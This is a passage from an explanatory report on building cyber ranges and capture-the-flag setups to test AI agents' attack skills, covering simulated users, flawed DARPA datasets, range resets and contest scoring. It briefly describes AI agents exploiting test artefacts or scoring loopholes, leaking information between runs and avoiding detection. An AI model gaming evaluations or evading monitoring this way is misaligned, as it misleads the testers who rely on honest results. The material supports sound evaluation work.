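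He then built a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of visiting each site after the current one. After the student opened a cinema's site, for example, there was a one-in-three chance that the next visit was to the same site. To avoid reproducing a single day exactly, the software swapped some sites for others of the same type, such as one cinema for another. It then wrote the results to timeline files.

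Defer expected these files to work in GHOSTS because they followed the format in the tutorials, but he didn't run them, and his printed examples suggest they wouldn't work properly. Delays are in milliseconds, since elsewhere in the thesis 30000 means 30 seconds, but the generated file gives a two-minute visit as 121, so the simulated student would leave after about an eighth of a second. The file also puts Brussels clock times in fields meant for universal time, which would start the day two hours late. One of its destinations is a Google server that nobody visits deliberately, because it only supplies parts of other web pages. These mistakes are easy to fix, and a single trial run would probably have exposed them.

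The academy's laboratory, cylab.be, later ran a newer version of GHOSTS. Its *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation* describes a trial attack with GHOSTS activity as background noise. The team used a physical machine because no cyber range was available. The trial demonstrated the software but did not show how much harder the noise makes an attack to find.

### Simulated users that run on language models

Simulated users that follow a fixed timeline can't answer unexpected questions. If an attacker posing as the IT department writes to a simulated clerk, the clerk can at most open the message. Language models could let simulated users reply, and can also supply the varied detail that scriptwriters rarely have time to write.

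The Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS ANIMATOR Overview* describes software that gives each simulated user a career, finances, relatives and colleagues, and can change the user's beliefs and relationships during an exercise. Other programs from the institute write social media posts and chat messages to suit a user's history. The chat program uses a language model on a local computer, so it could work in a range with no internet connection.

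In other projects, the language model writes a script and conventional software carries it out. *Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM-Driven Browser Automation* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan how an alarm-centre operator would use camera software. A program then performed the plan in a real browser. Security experts compared the results with human behaviour, and the paper concludes that the model can produce convincingly human interactions. The test covered one job with one application, which is much easier to imitate than an office worker's whole day.

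*Re-imagen* (2024) uses a similar arrangement to make a computer look used. A language model invents a person with habits, and software acts out those habits on a virtual machine, which leaves traces on its disk. The aim was to produce practice material for forensic investigators, but such traces could also make tests of AI agents more realistic, because real intruders look for old documents and saved passwords that a new machine would not have.

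Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2024) built simulated people as decoys that keep attackers busy. They used prompts to give language models different personalities, based on the five traits psychologists commonly measure, and found that their behaviour was plausible and differed measurably. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (2025) applies the idea to the agendas such agents plan for themselves. Variety is useful, but it doesn't show that any simulated person resembles a real employee.

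### How artificial traffic misled researchers

LARIAT grew out of a test network that Lincoln Laboratory built for DARPA in 1998. DARPA wanted a fair comparison of intrusion detectors, which developers had mostly tested on their own data. Recordings of real traffic were unsuitable, partly for privacy reasons and partly because nobody can be certain which connections in them are attacks, so a detector's misses and false alarms can't be counted.

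The laboratory therefore imitated the traffic between an Air Force base and the internet on an isolated network. Programs acted as secretaries, programmers and managers, sending mail, browsing and logging in to other machines. A few computers with modified software stood in for thousands. The laboratory launched attacks at known times, recorded the traffic and gave the recordings to research groups. In 1998 each group had seven weeks of labelled traffic to train its detector and two weeks of unlabelled traffic to test it.

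Lippmann and colleagues (2000) reported in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of attacks of the kinds in the training data, at ten false alarms a day. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, break-ins from outside and attempts to disable a service. The 1999 round added Windows machines and training weeks without attacks. The attack-free weeks suit anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else.

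In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory described its traffic as similar to an Air Force base's but had not shown that it would set off as many false alarms. False alarms come from unusual traffic, such as the steady stream of malformed packets that faulty software and badly configured machines send on real networks, and a detector tested without them looks better than it is. McHugh also criticised the mix of attacks, which had too few of the scans that make up most hostile traffic on real networks, and the counting of false alarms per day, since that number depends on how busy the network is.

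McHugh argued mainly from how the laboratory had designed and described its tests. Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the recordings with real traffic from a university in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*. One fault was in the "time to live", a counter in every packet that each router reduces by one. Computers usually start it at a round value such as 128 or 255. In the 1999 data, most background packets arrived with 127 or 254, while the values 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic. The attack packets had apparently crossed one more router than the others. A detector could therefore catch an attack by reading this counter, even though its value reflected only where the machines sat in the laboratory's network.

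The background was also too uniform. New client addresses and software versions kept appearing on the university network, but the artificial traffic had only a few, and most appeared early. An anomaly detector trained on this data would treat almost any new address as suspicious. That rule worked in the test because most new addresses did belong to attackers, but on a real network it would set off alarms all day. Mahoney and Chan wrote a deliberately crude detector that read one byte from the opening packet of each connection, and it still caught a substantial share of the attacks. The finding also cast doubt on their earlier results, because they had developed detectors on the same data.

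To fix this, they mixed real traffic into the recordings, so that a new address was no longer a rare event. Their detectors then caught fewer attacks, but a larger share of the remaining detections had a sensible reason. With this method, the tester has to make sure the detector can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart and learn them separately.

Defenders of the DARPA data had some reasonable replies. The artefacts do the most damage to evaluations of anomaly detectors. A signature detector looks for known attack patterns and learns nothing from the background traffic, so its detections are still valid, although its false alarm rate is not. Lincoln Laboratory also had no labelled public recording of real traffic, and outsiders could find the faults only because it released its data. Thomas, Sharma and Balakrishnan (2008) argued in *Usefulness of DARPA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System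 Evaluation* that a detector which does badly on this data is unlikely to do well on a real network. It is fair to use an easy test to rule out weak detectors, but most researchers wanted to report successes. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, judged the data no longer adequate for any current study.

The mistake matters for AI agents because they can exploit artefacts too. An agent might learn that the machines running real software are valuable and the simple stand-ins can be ignored, a clue it would not have on a real company's network. One precaution is to produce hostile and ordinary activity with the same tools. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) does this with Droids, a system inspired by GHOSTS. Its simulated users browse and open shared files at partly random times, and its simulated attackers use the same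 building blocks to carry out slow, quiet attacks. This removes differences in timing, though attackers placed elsewhere on the network could still be recognisable, as they were in 1999.

### Testing whether the traffic is realistic

The most direct test of realism is to compare the range with a real network of similar size. The tester records both for several weeks and measures, for example, connections per minute, their length, the amount of data sent and the number of sites each user visits. A simple measure of how much two such distributions differ is the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If 70% of connections on the real network last under a second but only 40% in the range do, the gap at that point is 0.3. Mahoney and Chan's work suggests also counting the addresses and software versions that appear only in the second half of each recording.

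A range can match a real network on each measure separately and still get the combination wrong. For example, it might have the right number of edited documents and the right amount of night-time traffic, but have the documents edited at night. Choosing which real network to compare it with is also a problem. Lamp and colleagues made a separate data set for each term because the devices and their activity changed so much. The builder of the wholesaler's range would have to borrow recordings from a similar firm.

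Another test is to show experts a mixture of real and simulated sessions and ask which are which. This is more demanding than asking them to rate an exercise for realism, because they have to give a definite answer for each session. Someone guessing on 20 sessions will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the simulation has a visible fault. A score of 10 is weaker evidence that it has none, since the expert may not have known what to look for.

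Software can look for faults that people miss. Lamp and colleagues built PHASE, which uses ordinary network logs that record when each connection took place, how long it lasted and how much data it carried. It divides each device's day into one-minute intervals, and a neural network classifies the activity as human or non-human. For training data, a panel of five people who knew the network used address records to identify devices that people operate, such as laptops, and automatic ones, such as thermostats. PHASE separated the two with over 90% accuracy.

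Lamp and colleagues then tried PHASE on a widely used simulated user, the human plugin for MITRE's Caldera, a program that automates attacks for testing. They found consistent differences between the plugin and real people. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classification, identified the ones that distinguished the plugin from real people, and used the results to write a more human-like configuration. This is more useful to a builder than a low questionnaire score because it shows what to change.

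The accuracy figure may overstate how well PHASE recognizes human activity. The labels describe devices, so PHASE may have learned to tell laptops from thermostats, which is easier than telling a person at a laptop from a program at a laptop. Human activity is also usually the smaller share of traffic, so a classifier can score well by answering "non-human" most of the time. A builder who keeps adjusting simulated users until they pass one classifier may only be hiding the features it measures, so the final check should use a different classifier.

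The choice of test also depends on whether the range is testing a defender or an attacker. A defender watches the network, so connection logs matter. An attacker on the wholesaler's desktop sees mail, documents and browser history, and PHASE would not detect unrealistic content there, such as an inbox in which every message is two lines long and none mentions bicycles.

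## How is a range returned to its starting state?

An attacker changes a network while moving through it. In the bicycle-parts wholesaler's range, an AI agent might reset a password, create an account for itself, save stolen credentials in a shared folder and crash the stock server. The next agent would face a network that is partly open and partly broken. Testers therefore return the range to a known starting state before each run, so that every attempt has the same conditions.

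### Why one run must not affect the next

A model's outputs vary between runs, as Anthropic explains in an engineering article on evaluating agents, so testers run the same task several times and report how often the agent succeeded. That figure is only meaningful if no run affects the outcome of another.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reaching the payroll database from a clean start, and a successful agent leaves behind an account that gives every later agent access. If the range isn't reset between runs, run *n* succeeds if it or any earlier run would have succeeded from a clean start, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 20% for the first run, 36% for the second and 89% for the tenth. Over ten runs, the testers would see an average of 6.4 successes and report a 64% success rate. Damage can lower the reported rate instead, because if an agent deletes the database in the third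 run, the remaining seven can't succeed.

The agent has to start afresh too, without notes from earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues started each run on their generated ranges with a new agent context. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, creates a separate container and a separate copy of the targets for each attempt. It also checks that the targets are ready and cleans up after each run.

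### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine. To save the disk, the hypervisor stops writing to the existing disk file and records all later changes in a new one. To return to the snapshot, it discards the new file, which is quick even if the attacker changed thousands of files. The hypervisor can also save the machine's memory, so that the machine resumes with its programs running and its users logged in.

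A disk-only snapshot would not save one of the wholesaler's planted weaknesses, the administrator's credentials in the stock server's memory, so a script would have to log the administrator in again after every reset.

Crate, a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency has run since 2008, restores whole networks from snapshots. According to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), its operators can snapshot a network right after deploying it or after adjusting it by hand. Manual adjustments are convenient, but they exist only in the snapshot, so operators who later need to rebuild the network have to remember what they changed.

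Snapshots also restore only the virtual machines, not the settings of a physical firewall or the contents of a shared folder on another computer.

### Clones and containers

A copy-on-write clone is a virtual machine that reads from a shared master image and writes its own changes to a separate file. For the wholesaler's eight desktops, the range might store one 40-gigabyte image and eight 2-gigabyte files of changes, a total of 56 gigabytes. Eight full copies would take more than 320. To reset a desktop, the software deletes its file of changes and starts a new clone.

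Clones usually start from a disk image, so they have no programs running and nobody logged in. They also begin with the same name and internal identifiers, which scripts must change before the machines join the directory service. If someone alters the master image by mistake, every clone that depends on it can fail.

Master images also go out of date. Mirkovic, Alwabel and Faber (2012), in *Beyond Disk Imaging for Preserving User State in Network Testbeds*, found that testbed users saved so many images that updating them became very time-consuming. Experiments ended up on old images that had known flaws and, in some cases, were not supported by new hardware. A range builder may include old flaws deliberately, but others become public after the builder saves the image, so the range can become easier over time as new attacks on its software appear.

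Containers work similarly. Each one adds a temporary layer to a shared image, and deleting the container deletes that layer. But folders the tester attached from the host computer survive, and changes to the shared kernel can too. Testers who attach a folder to collect results should make sure the next agent can't read it.

### Rebuilding from code

The most thorough way to reset virtual machines is to delete them and rebuild the range from its description. On Crate, scripts configure the Windows domain, create users from lists of names and install software. Rebuilding also tests whether the description is complete, because any undocumented manual change disappears.

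However, two rebuilds may differ. If a script installs the latest version of a program, a range built in June may have a flaw that one built in September lacks. Builders can prevent this by keeping local copies of the installers. A rebuild also erases the range's history, such as weeks of email between simulated users, unless the scripts restore it from a saved copy.

### Re-imaging physical computers

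Emulab, the University of Utah's testbed, gives researchers full control of physical computers that other researchers will use later. Hibler, Stoller and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, Scalable Disk Imaging with Frisbee*, explain that one user's settings could affect the next user's results, and a malicious user could leave something on the disk to attack the next experiment. Emulab therefore overwrites the disk. Correcting only the files that differ would require sending less data, but it wouldn't work on a corrupted file system.

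Frisbee, a program by Hibler and colleagues, sends one disk image to many computers at the same time. It wrote a total of 50 gigabytes to 80 disks in 34 seconds, or about 625 megabytes per disk. It is fast partly because it skips the parts of the disk that the image doesn't use. Its developers warn that this can expose the previous user's data, because deleted files may remain in the skipped areas. An AI agent that searched those areas could find an earlier agent's notes or the flag.

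Re-imaging also depends on the computer starting the imaging program rather than whatever is on its disk. Operators of DETERLab, the DETER project's facility, turn off booting from the hard drive for this reason. *Trusted Disk Loading in the Emulab Network Testbed* (Cutler, Hibler and colleagues, 2010) describes how a malicious user could get round such a setting by changing the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer, so that it boots from the disk again. A program on the disk could then imitate the imaging process and report that it had finished. Emulab's server would accept this because it relied partly on the computers' own reports.

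Cutler and colleagues built a prototype that detects this trick with a tamper-resistant chip, the Trusted Platform Module. As the computer starts, each stage calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next stage before running it. The chip combines that hash with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value + hash of the next stage)

Software can add to the value held in the computer's security chip but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. The chip signs the value together with a one-time number, so nobody can reuse an old answer, and the server compares the value with the one a correct start would produce. If they differ, or if the computer takes too long to answer, the server switches it off and emails the operators.

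The hypervisor resets a virtual machine by replacing its disk from outside, so software on the machine can't fake the reset unless the attacker has also broken into the hypervisor.

### Clocks, tickets and directory servers

A virtual machine that resumes from a memory snapshot may still show the time when the snapshot was saved. Kerberos, the usual login system in Windows networks, by default rejects logins between machines whose clocks differ by more than five minutes. If the stock server's clock jumps to the present and the directory server's does not, the agent's next step fails even if the agent made no mistake.

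Correcting all the clocks causes a different problem. Kerberos gives each user a ticket, a temporary proof of identity that lasts ten hours by default. If testers save the range on Monday and restore it on Thursday, the saved tickets have expired, and an attack that depends on stealing one may fail. Certificates, which prove a server's identity, last longer but can also expire, so a range that worked in spring may stop working in autumn.

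One solution is to put a time server inside the range and start every run at the same simulated date. Saved tickets and certificates stay valid, and the simulated users begin at the same point in their working day. But an agent that can see the real date may notice the difference. Alternatively, the range can keep real time, with scripts that log the users in again and issue new certificates after each reset. The tester then has to take the time of day into account, because a simulated clerk who works from 08:30 to 16:30 will not open an invoice at 02:00.

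When a network has several directory servers, they copy changes to each other and number them to track which ones each server has received. If a tester restores only one server, it may reuse numbers that the others have already received, and they will ignore its new changes. Recent versions of Windows Server can detect this on many hypervisors, but it is simpler to restore all the servers from snapshots taken together.

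The wholesaler's range has only one directory server, but each Windows machine shares a secret password with it and by default changes that password every 30 days. If testers restore only one desktop and it returns to an older password, it may lose access to the domain, so they should save and restore all 17 virtual machines together.

Physical equipment needs a separate reset. When a range's virtual machines return to their snapshots, an industrial controller connected to the range keeps its altered program, and a valve the attacker opened stays open.

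### How long set-up takes

The time needed to create a range's machines depends heavily on how many there are. Yamin and Katt deployed five copies of a 15-machine network, 75 machines in all, in about five minutes. Deploying nearly 400 machines took them 37 minutes, but they paused for one minute after each of the 20 networks to avoid overloading the cloud software. If the 37 minutes included those pauses, the pauses made up about half of the total.

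Large exercises take far longer. Locked Shields lasts two days but needs its range for more than 30. Ear and colleagues cite a study by Max Smeets for this, although Smeets gives the exercise's length as three days in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The month of preparation includes a trial called the Partner Run, which Cybernetica's *How to prepare for the world's largest live-fire cyber defence exercise* describes as a way to get the range ready. A rehearsal changes the range as a real attack does, so the organisers have to clean it up before the exercise begins.

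### An example with 100 runs

Suppose a tester wants 100 independent one-hour runs on the wholesaler's range. A complete rebuild takes 40 minutes, and restoring a snapshot takes an assumed three minutes.

| | Rebuild (40 minutes) | Snapshot (3 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 resets, one after another | 67 hours | 5 hours |
| Resets and runs, one copy of the range | 167 hours | 105 hours |
| Resets and runs, ten copies at once | 17 hours | 10.5 hours |

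Snapshots save about 62 hours on a single copy of the range, but only about six with ten copies, because the copies can be reset in parallel. The 40-minute rebuild time is also a cautious estimate. It is close to Yamin and Katt's time for 400 machines, and a 17-machine range should be quicker to create, although installing software and setting up the Windows domain add time. If a rebuild took ten minutes, 100 in series would take about 17 hours, and some testers might prefer rebuilding because it is cleaner.

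At 68 gigabytes of memory per copy, ten copies of the range need 680 gigabytes, plus some for the simple stand-ins and the hypervisors. Ten fully emulated copies would need 1,640 gigabytes. If a reset must reload all of a copy's memory in three minutes, the storage must supply about 380 megabytes per second for one copy and 3.8 gigabytes per second for ten copies that reset together. With slower storage, resetting all ten together would take longer than the assumed three minutes.

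Giving each copy less memory saves money but may affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The gap may differ on a cyber range, but every run should at least get the same resources. The ten copies also need separate virtual networks, or agents in different runs could attack each other's machines. Organisers of capture-the-flag contests use separate copies for players for similar reasons.

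### What a reset can't undo

A reset affects only the systems that the tester controls and has included in it. If an agent emails someone outside the range or uploads a file to a public website, restoring the virtual machines doesn't recall the email or delete the file. Later agents may then find what an earlier one left online. Material can also persist in a results folder, a shared software store or a memory file that the agent's own tools keep between runs. Before testing, it helps to list every place where the agent can write and decide how to clear each one.

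### Checking that the reset worked

The most direct way to check a reset is to leave traces on purpose. Beforehand, the tester adds a file to the file server, creates an account in the directory, starts a program on a desktop and opens a port in the firewall. If any of these remains afterwards, the reset was incomplete. The tester should check from outside the machines where possible, since malicious software on a machine can falsify the results of checks run there.

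Comparing every disk in full with the master would catch more, but Cutler and colleagues judged this impractical on Emulab because hashing large disks takes too long. A tester can instead compare a short list of items that an attacker would probably change, such as accounts, scheduled tasks, running programs and firewall rules. This is quick but misses changes to anything not on the list.

The range also has to work after the reset. A health check can run the intended attack as a script and confirm that it reaches the database. The script also changes the network, so the tester has to reset the range again afterwards or run the check on a separate copy.

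Another precaution is to put a new flag in the database before each run. Yamin and Katt gave each team in their competition different flags to stop teams copying from each other. With AI agents, an old flag appearing in a new run would prove that information had leaked between runs.

Leaks can also show up in the results. If an agent succeeds in 10 of the first 50 runs and 22 of the last 50, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. A leftover account could be the cause, or the model's provider may have changed the model.

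Testers need access to the machines to do most of this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests on Hack The Box's Pro Labs, commercial training networks where testers can't inspect the machines or collect their logs. On one of these networks, eight of ten runs with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because the connection dropped or the tools froze, with at most one of 27 flags found. Counting those eight runs as failures by the model would have been misleading.

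Jiang and colleagues repeated runs that the infrastructure had interrupted, but counted refusals, early exits and exhausted budgets as failures. This rule is sensible if the tester sets it in advance and investigates each interruption. An agent can crash a server itself, and repeating every crashed run would give a careless agent extra attempts.

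## How do capture-the-flag contests host players who attack them?

The organisers of a capture-the-flag contest often can't reset a target between attempts, as a tester can reset a range between runs, because hundreds of people may attack the same program at once. Any of those players can break it for the others, so organisers have developed ways to keep players apart and to check that a target still works. People testing AI agents later used the contests' puzzles in their own tests and ran into the puzzles' limits.

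### Jeopardy and attack-defence contests

In a jeopardy contest, teams earn points by finding flags hidden in separate puzzles, such as a recording of network traffic, a program to take apart or a web server with a flaw. The teams don't interact.

In an attack-defence contest, every team receives an identical server that runs several services, such as a web forum. The organisers have planted flaws in them. A team that finds a flaw can repair it on its own server and use it to steal flags from teams that haven't. Teams only do well if their services keep working, because otherwise the easiest defence would be to switch them off.

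Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of iCTF*, argue that only attack-defence contests deserve the name "capture the flag", and compare jeopardy puzzles to a take-home exam. They had run iCTF, an attack-defence contest for universities, since 2003, and it had grown from 7 teams to 123. Such contests are much harder to organise than jeopardy ones, and only eight of the top 50 contests on the listing site CTFtime in 2014 used this format. If a fault in their software stops the game, the organisers can lose months of work, because the players have already seen the services and a fair rerun needs new ones.

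### A fresh copy for each player

Many jeopardy puzzles end with the player running commands on the organisers' server. If all players share one copy of the puzzle, one player can replace the program, leave a back door in a temporary folder or stop the service for everyone, according to the documentation of rCTF, a contest platform.

Google's *kCTF in 8 minutes* explains that the company's contest software, kCTF, runs each puzzle inside nsjail, a sandbox that creates a new environment for every connection. The environment contains only the files that the puzzle's author has listed, and the author limits the resources it can use. A player who takes over the puzzle's program controls only that environment. rCTF recommends a similar sandbox that also cuts the program off from the network, so the player can't use it to attack other machines. All these environments still share one Linux kernel,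 so a player who attacks the kernel could escape.

Some players abuse the infrastructure, for example by mining cryptocurrency on it. Organisers can respond by requiring a proof of work, a calculation that the player's computer must finish before it can connect. Google's *kCTF Infrastructure Walkthrough* suggests ten seconds or more for a real contest. At ten seconds per connection, a player who connects 20 times needs only about three minutes of computing, but someone who opens 10,000 connections needs about 28 hours.

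A new environment for each connection doesn't suit every puzzle, because an attack on a website may take many connections and depend on changes made by earlier ones. The organisers of TJCTF use an "instancer", which starts a copy of the website for one team on request and shuts it down after a set time. They also run a very simple simulated user, a program that visits websites so that puzzles can require the attacker to trick a visitor.

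kCTF places a second container beside each puzzle to run a health check. Google recommends that the check carry out the intended attack. If the attack fails, Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, stops sending players to that copy and restarts it. AI testers need this check even more than contest organisers do, because human players will complain about a broken puzzle.

Contest organisers and range builders now use much of the same software. In *CTF as a Service*, Jimeno Miguel and Izal Azcárate (2026) built a contest platform for universities on Proxmox, which manages virtual machines, and set it up from code. Ghanem named Proxmox as one of the tools his team was exploring for AISI's ranges.

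### Checkers and changing flags

The organisers of an attack-defence contest have to find out, round after round, whether each team's services work and whether anyone has broken into them. The iCTF framework, which Vigna and colleagues built so that others could run such contests, does this with a program called the scorebot. One of their examples is a small social network in which every user has a name, a password and a private status message. In each round, the scorebot visits every team's copy:

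1. It creates a user with a new password and stores a new flag as that user's status.
2. After a random delay, it logs in with the password and reads the flag back.
3. It also uses the site as an ordinary visitor would, to check that the other functions work.

Attackers know the user's name but not the password, so they need a flaw that lets them read the status without logging in. They submit the stolen flag on the contest's website, which awards points if the flag arrives in time. Because the flag changes, each submission shows when the break-in happened.

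A defending team can't protect itself by altering the flag, since the scorebot would detect the change in step 2. The scorebot rates a service as "up" if everything works, "down" if it can't connect to the service, and "non-functional" if the service returns a wrong answer, which a careless repair might cause.

A team that could recognise the scorebot could respond properly to it and ignore everyone else. The framework therefore makes the scorebot's connections appear to come from randomly chosen teams. The scorebot also stores and reads fake flags, so defenders don't know which flag counts and have to protect them all. The 1999 DARPA recordings lacked this kind of disguise.

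Each service runs under its own user account, so breaking into one doesn't expose the flags of the others. The software can only add entries to the score table, each with a reason, so organisers can recalculate the result if they find an error. *ctf gameserver*, which other organisers started in 2015, is similarly divided into a controller, checkers and a server for submitted flags.

Reusing services is harder because players publish their solutions after a contest. Vigna and colleagues recommend writing new services whenever fairness matters. According to UC Santa Barbara's *iCTF*, a history of the contest, the 2014 edition reused 42 old services, but in 2015 every team had to contribute a new service, which produced 35 new ones.

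### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016, DARPA held an attack-defence contest between programs that had to find software flaws, prove they existed and repair them without human help. DARPA wanted to speed up software repair, because experts could take months to analyse an attack and distribute a fix. More than 100 teams showed interest, and seven reached the final.

The machines attacked programs written for DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest. DARPA (2014) described it as "incompatible with any other software in the world". Programs use system calls to get services from an operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait, reserve memory, release memory and get random numbers. A program couldn't open a connection to another computer, so an attacker who took one over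 could do very little with it. The attacks were also useless elsewhere, because each exploited a flaw in a program that existed only for the contest.

DARPA had other reasons for this design. It wanted the machines to work everything out for themselves, so the programs didn't use any known network protocol. The design also made the contest easier to enter, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an account by the team that came third. The team's analysis software needed a model of what every system call does, and writing seven models is much less work than writing 300.

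A machine could prove a break-in without doing any damage. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped design the scoring, describe two kinds of proof in *House Rules* (2018). In one, the attacking machine had to crash the program so that two of the processor's registers held values agreed beforehand with the referees' software, which stood in for taking control of a computer. In the other, it had to return four consecutive bytes from an area of memory filled with random data, which stood in for stealing a secret.

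The final took place on 4 August 2016 in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom. Each team had 64 powerful servers. DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*, a report from the day, mentions that the organisers insisted that all cables stay visible, to show that nobody was secretly helping the machines. The teams watched from sofas with no connection to their machines. These precautions were mainly meant to prevent human help, but DARPA had also planned for the attacked programs to run on a closed, monitored network, which contained the attacks.

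The organisers also had to protect the contest from its players, because the machines kept submitting software that the organisers ran. Prizes of up to $6.75 million gave players a reason to cheat. Thompson and Vidas (2018) built a system to check the submissions for attempts to subvert the contest.

### How the scoring worked

The final had 96 rounds over about ten hours. For each program in each round, a machine's score was the product of three numbers:

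score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the machine's repaired version of the program was slow, used too much memory or gave wrong answers. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program in that round and 1 if one had. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine had broken into. A machine that had perfect availability, kept every rival out and broke into three of them scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

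Installing a repaired version of a program set availability to 0 for one round, to imitate the effect of downtime. If a machine that wasn't attacking anybody repaired a program under attack, it lost 1 point in that round and earned it back in the next, because its score rose from 1 to 2. If it repaired a program that nobody was attacking, it lost 2 points and gained nothing unless an attack came later. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs in the final, so Price and colleagues concluded that machines would have scored more by waiting for an attack before repairing a program. Several lost points by repairing programs in advance.

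Other behaviour surprised the organisers more. After scoring, one team's attacks put the victim's program into an endless loop, using up processor time that its other services needed. Another team's machine guessed at the secret bytes when it had no real attack, since failed attacks carried no penalty, and once guessed correctly. An AI agent that tries many approaches could find the same gaps in a scoring rule, so Price and colleagues' advice to attack the rules before the contest applies to AI tests too.

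Kerner reports in *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* that a system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. LegitBS (2016), the organisers of that year's DEF CON contest, adopted the DARPA challenge's game format and planned to let the winning machine play against the human teams.

### What the Cyber Grand Challenge gave up

DARPA summed up the design as "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". The Cyber Grand Challenge tested a narrow set of skills. All the planted flaws were memory-corruption errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. None of the weaknesses in the bicycle-parts wholesaler's network is of this kind, so a machine could have won the contest without being able to exploit any of them. Each team also defended only one host, so the contest didn't test lateral movement.

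The programs were much smaller than real network services, which distorted the scoring. Even a tiny addition to a program that used very little memory could push its availability score to zero. To make the programs bigger, the organisers added a PDF file and a pointless calculation to each one. Teams deleted both and used the saved space for general protections that made flaws harder to exploit but did not repair them. Thompson (2018), in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse*, reports that the machines found and exploited specific flaws but mostly relied on such protections for defence.

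Thompson also found that half of the successful attacks did not work as the programs' authors had intended. The authors wrote the programs for the contest and had to supply working attacks, repaired versions and tests, yet they still left in flaws they didn't know about. Range builders who combine large commercial programs should expect at least as many unknown flaws.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. They expected the contest's machines to struggle with real software, just as those cars would have struggled in a city. The results are evidence of what automated systems could do with small programs, but much weaker evidence of what they could do with the software that companies run. A later project, *cb multios*, adapted the contest's programs so that researchers could use them outside DECREE with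 ordinary analysis tools.

A purpose-built operating system would be a less suitable test for today's AI agents. Much of the danger from an agent could come from its knowledge of real products, such as how Windows stores passwords, and DECREE would make that knowledge useless. An agent's failure there would be weak evidence about the risk to a company. The design is still attractive for measuring whether an agent can find unfamiliar flaws, because the resulting attacks would be harmless if they got out.

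### Why AI testers took up CTFs

Many AI evaluations in 2023 consisted of questions and graded answers. Ghanem explains that AISI moved early to CTF challenges because it often had little time with a new model before release and needed automated tests. A CTF is easy to grade because a program only has to check whether the agent returned the right string.

Public contests also let testers compare agents with people at no extra cost. Organisers record how long the first team took to solve each puzzle, and testers use this "first solve time" as a rough measure of difficulty. It is rough because it reflects only the fastest team and depends on how many teams played and which puzzles they tried first.

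Public challenges have published solutions, which may be in an AI model's training data. AISI therefore commissioned its own challenges, even before it started adapting public ones. The new challenges had no human results, so AISI had to get people to attempt them.

Ghanem described further limits, besides the flat container networks, the almost exclusive use of Linux and the lack of false leads that led AISI to build ranges:

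- **All-or-nothing scores.** An agent that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same mark as one that never starts. AISI added checkpoints along the way and used automatic graders to read the logs and find where agents got stuck.
- **No defenders.** Few challenges include realistic monitoring, so an agent can make as much noise as it likes. Ghanem said that whether an agent can avoid detection is probably the first thing he would check.
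- **No effect beyond the flag.** Finding a string doesn't show that an agent could copy the data out of a network or make something happen in the physical world.
- **No dull work.** Real intrusions involve a lot of tedious exploration, which organisers leave out because players wouldn't enjoy it. Ghanem thinks this is probably where the difference between people and models matters most.

He didn't regard any of these as essential to the format, since a tester could add monitoring or decoy machines to a challenge. CTFs keep one advantage over ranges because they isolate a skill. If an agent fails on a 16-machine network, the tester has to work out why, whereas a failure on a single flawed web server already narrows down the cause.

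### Cybench and later benchmarks

Cybench, a 2024 collection of 40 tasks from CTF contests, turned this approach into a standard test. Ghanem valued its first solve times, which let testers use human effort to describe how hard a problem an agent could solve. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) that AI companies had widely adopted Cybench by late 2025.

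CAIBench combines several existing tests, including 38 of Cybench's tasks, and adds attack-defence contests between AI agents. Nearly all of its more than 10,000 items are questions about security, and only 117 are jeopardy challenges. One set of 23 challenges was already too easy in 2025, since the best models could solve most of them. Models answered about 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, but succeeded in only 20–40% of the attack-defence scenarios and 22% of the challenges involving robots.

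Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security is different from being able to attack and defend. That is plausible, but the percentages come from tests of different difficulty, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much skill is missing. Matching the agent software well to the model improved attack-defence results by a factor of up to 2.6, so a low score may partly reflect a poor match. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which develops one such agent system, and therefore have an interest in showing that the software matters. Even CAIBench's "cyber range" exercises run in Docker containers, so Ghanem's objection to container-based tests still applies.

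These scores describe the models of 2025, and later models are stronger. By 2026, researchers such as Jiang and colleagues were testing agents on whole networks. A network with many flags lets testers give an agent partial credit. Once the strongest models solve nearly every puzzle in a set, testers can no longer use it to rank them, but they can still use it as a cheap check that an agent and its tools work before an expensive run on a range.

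## How do ranges keep attacks from reaching real systems?
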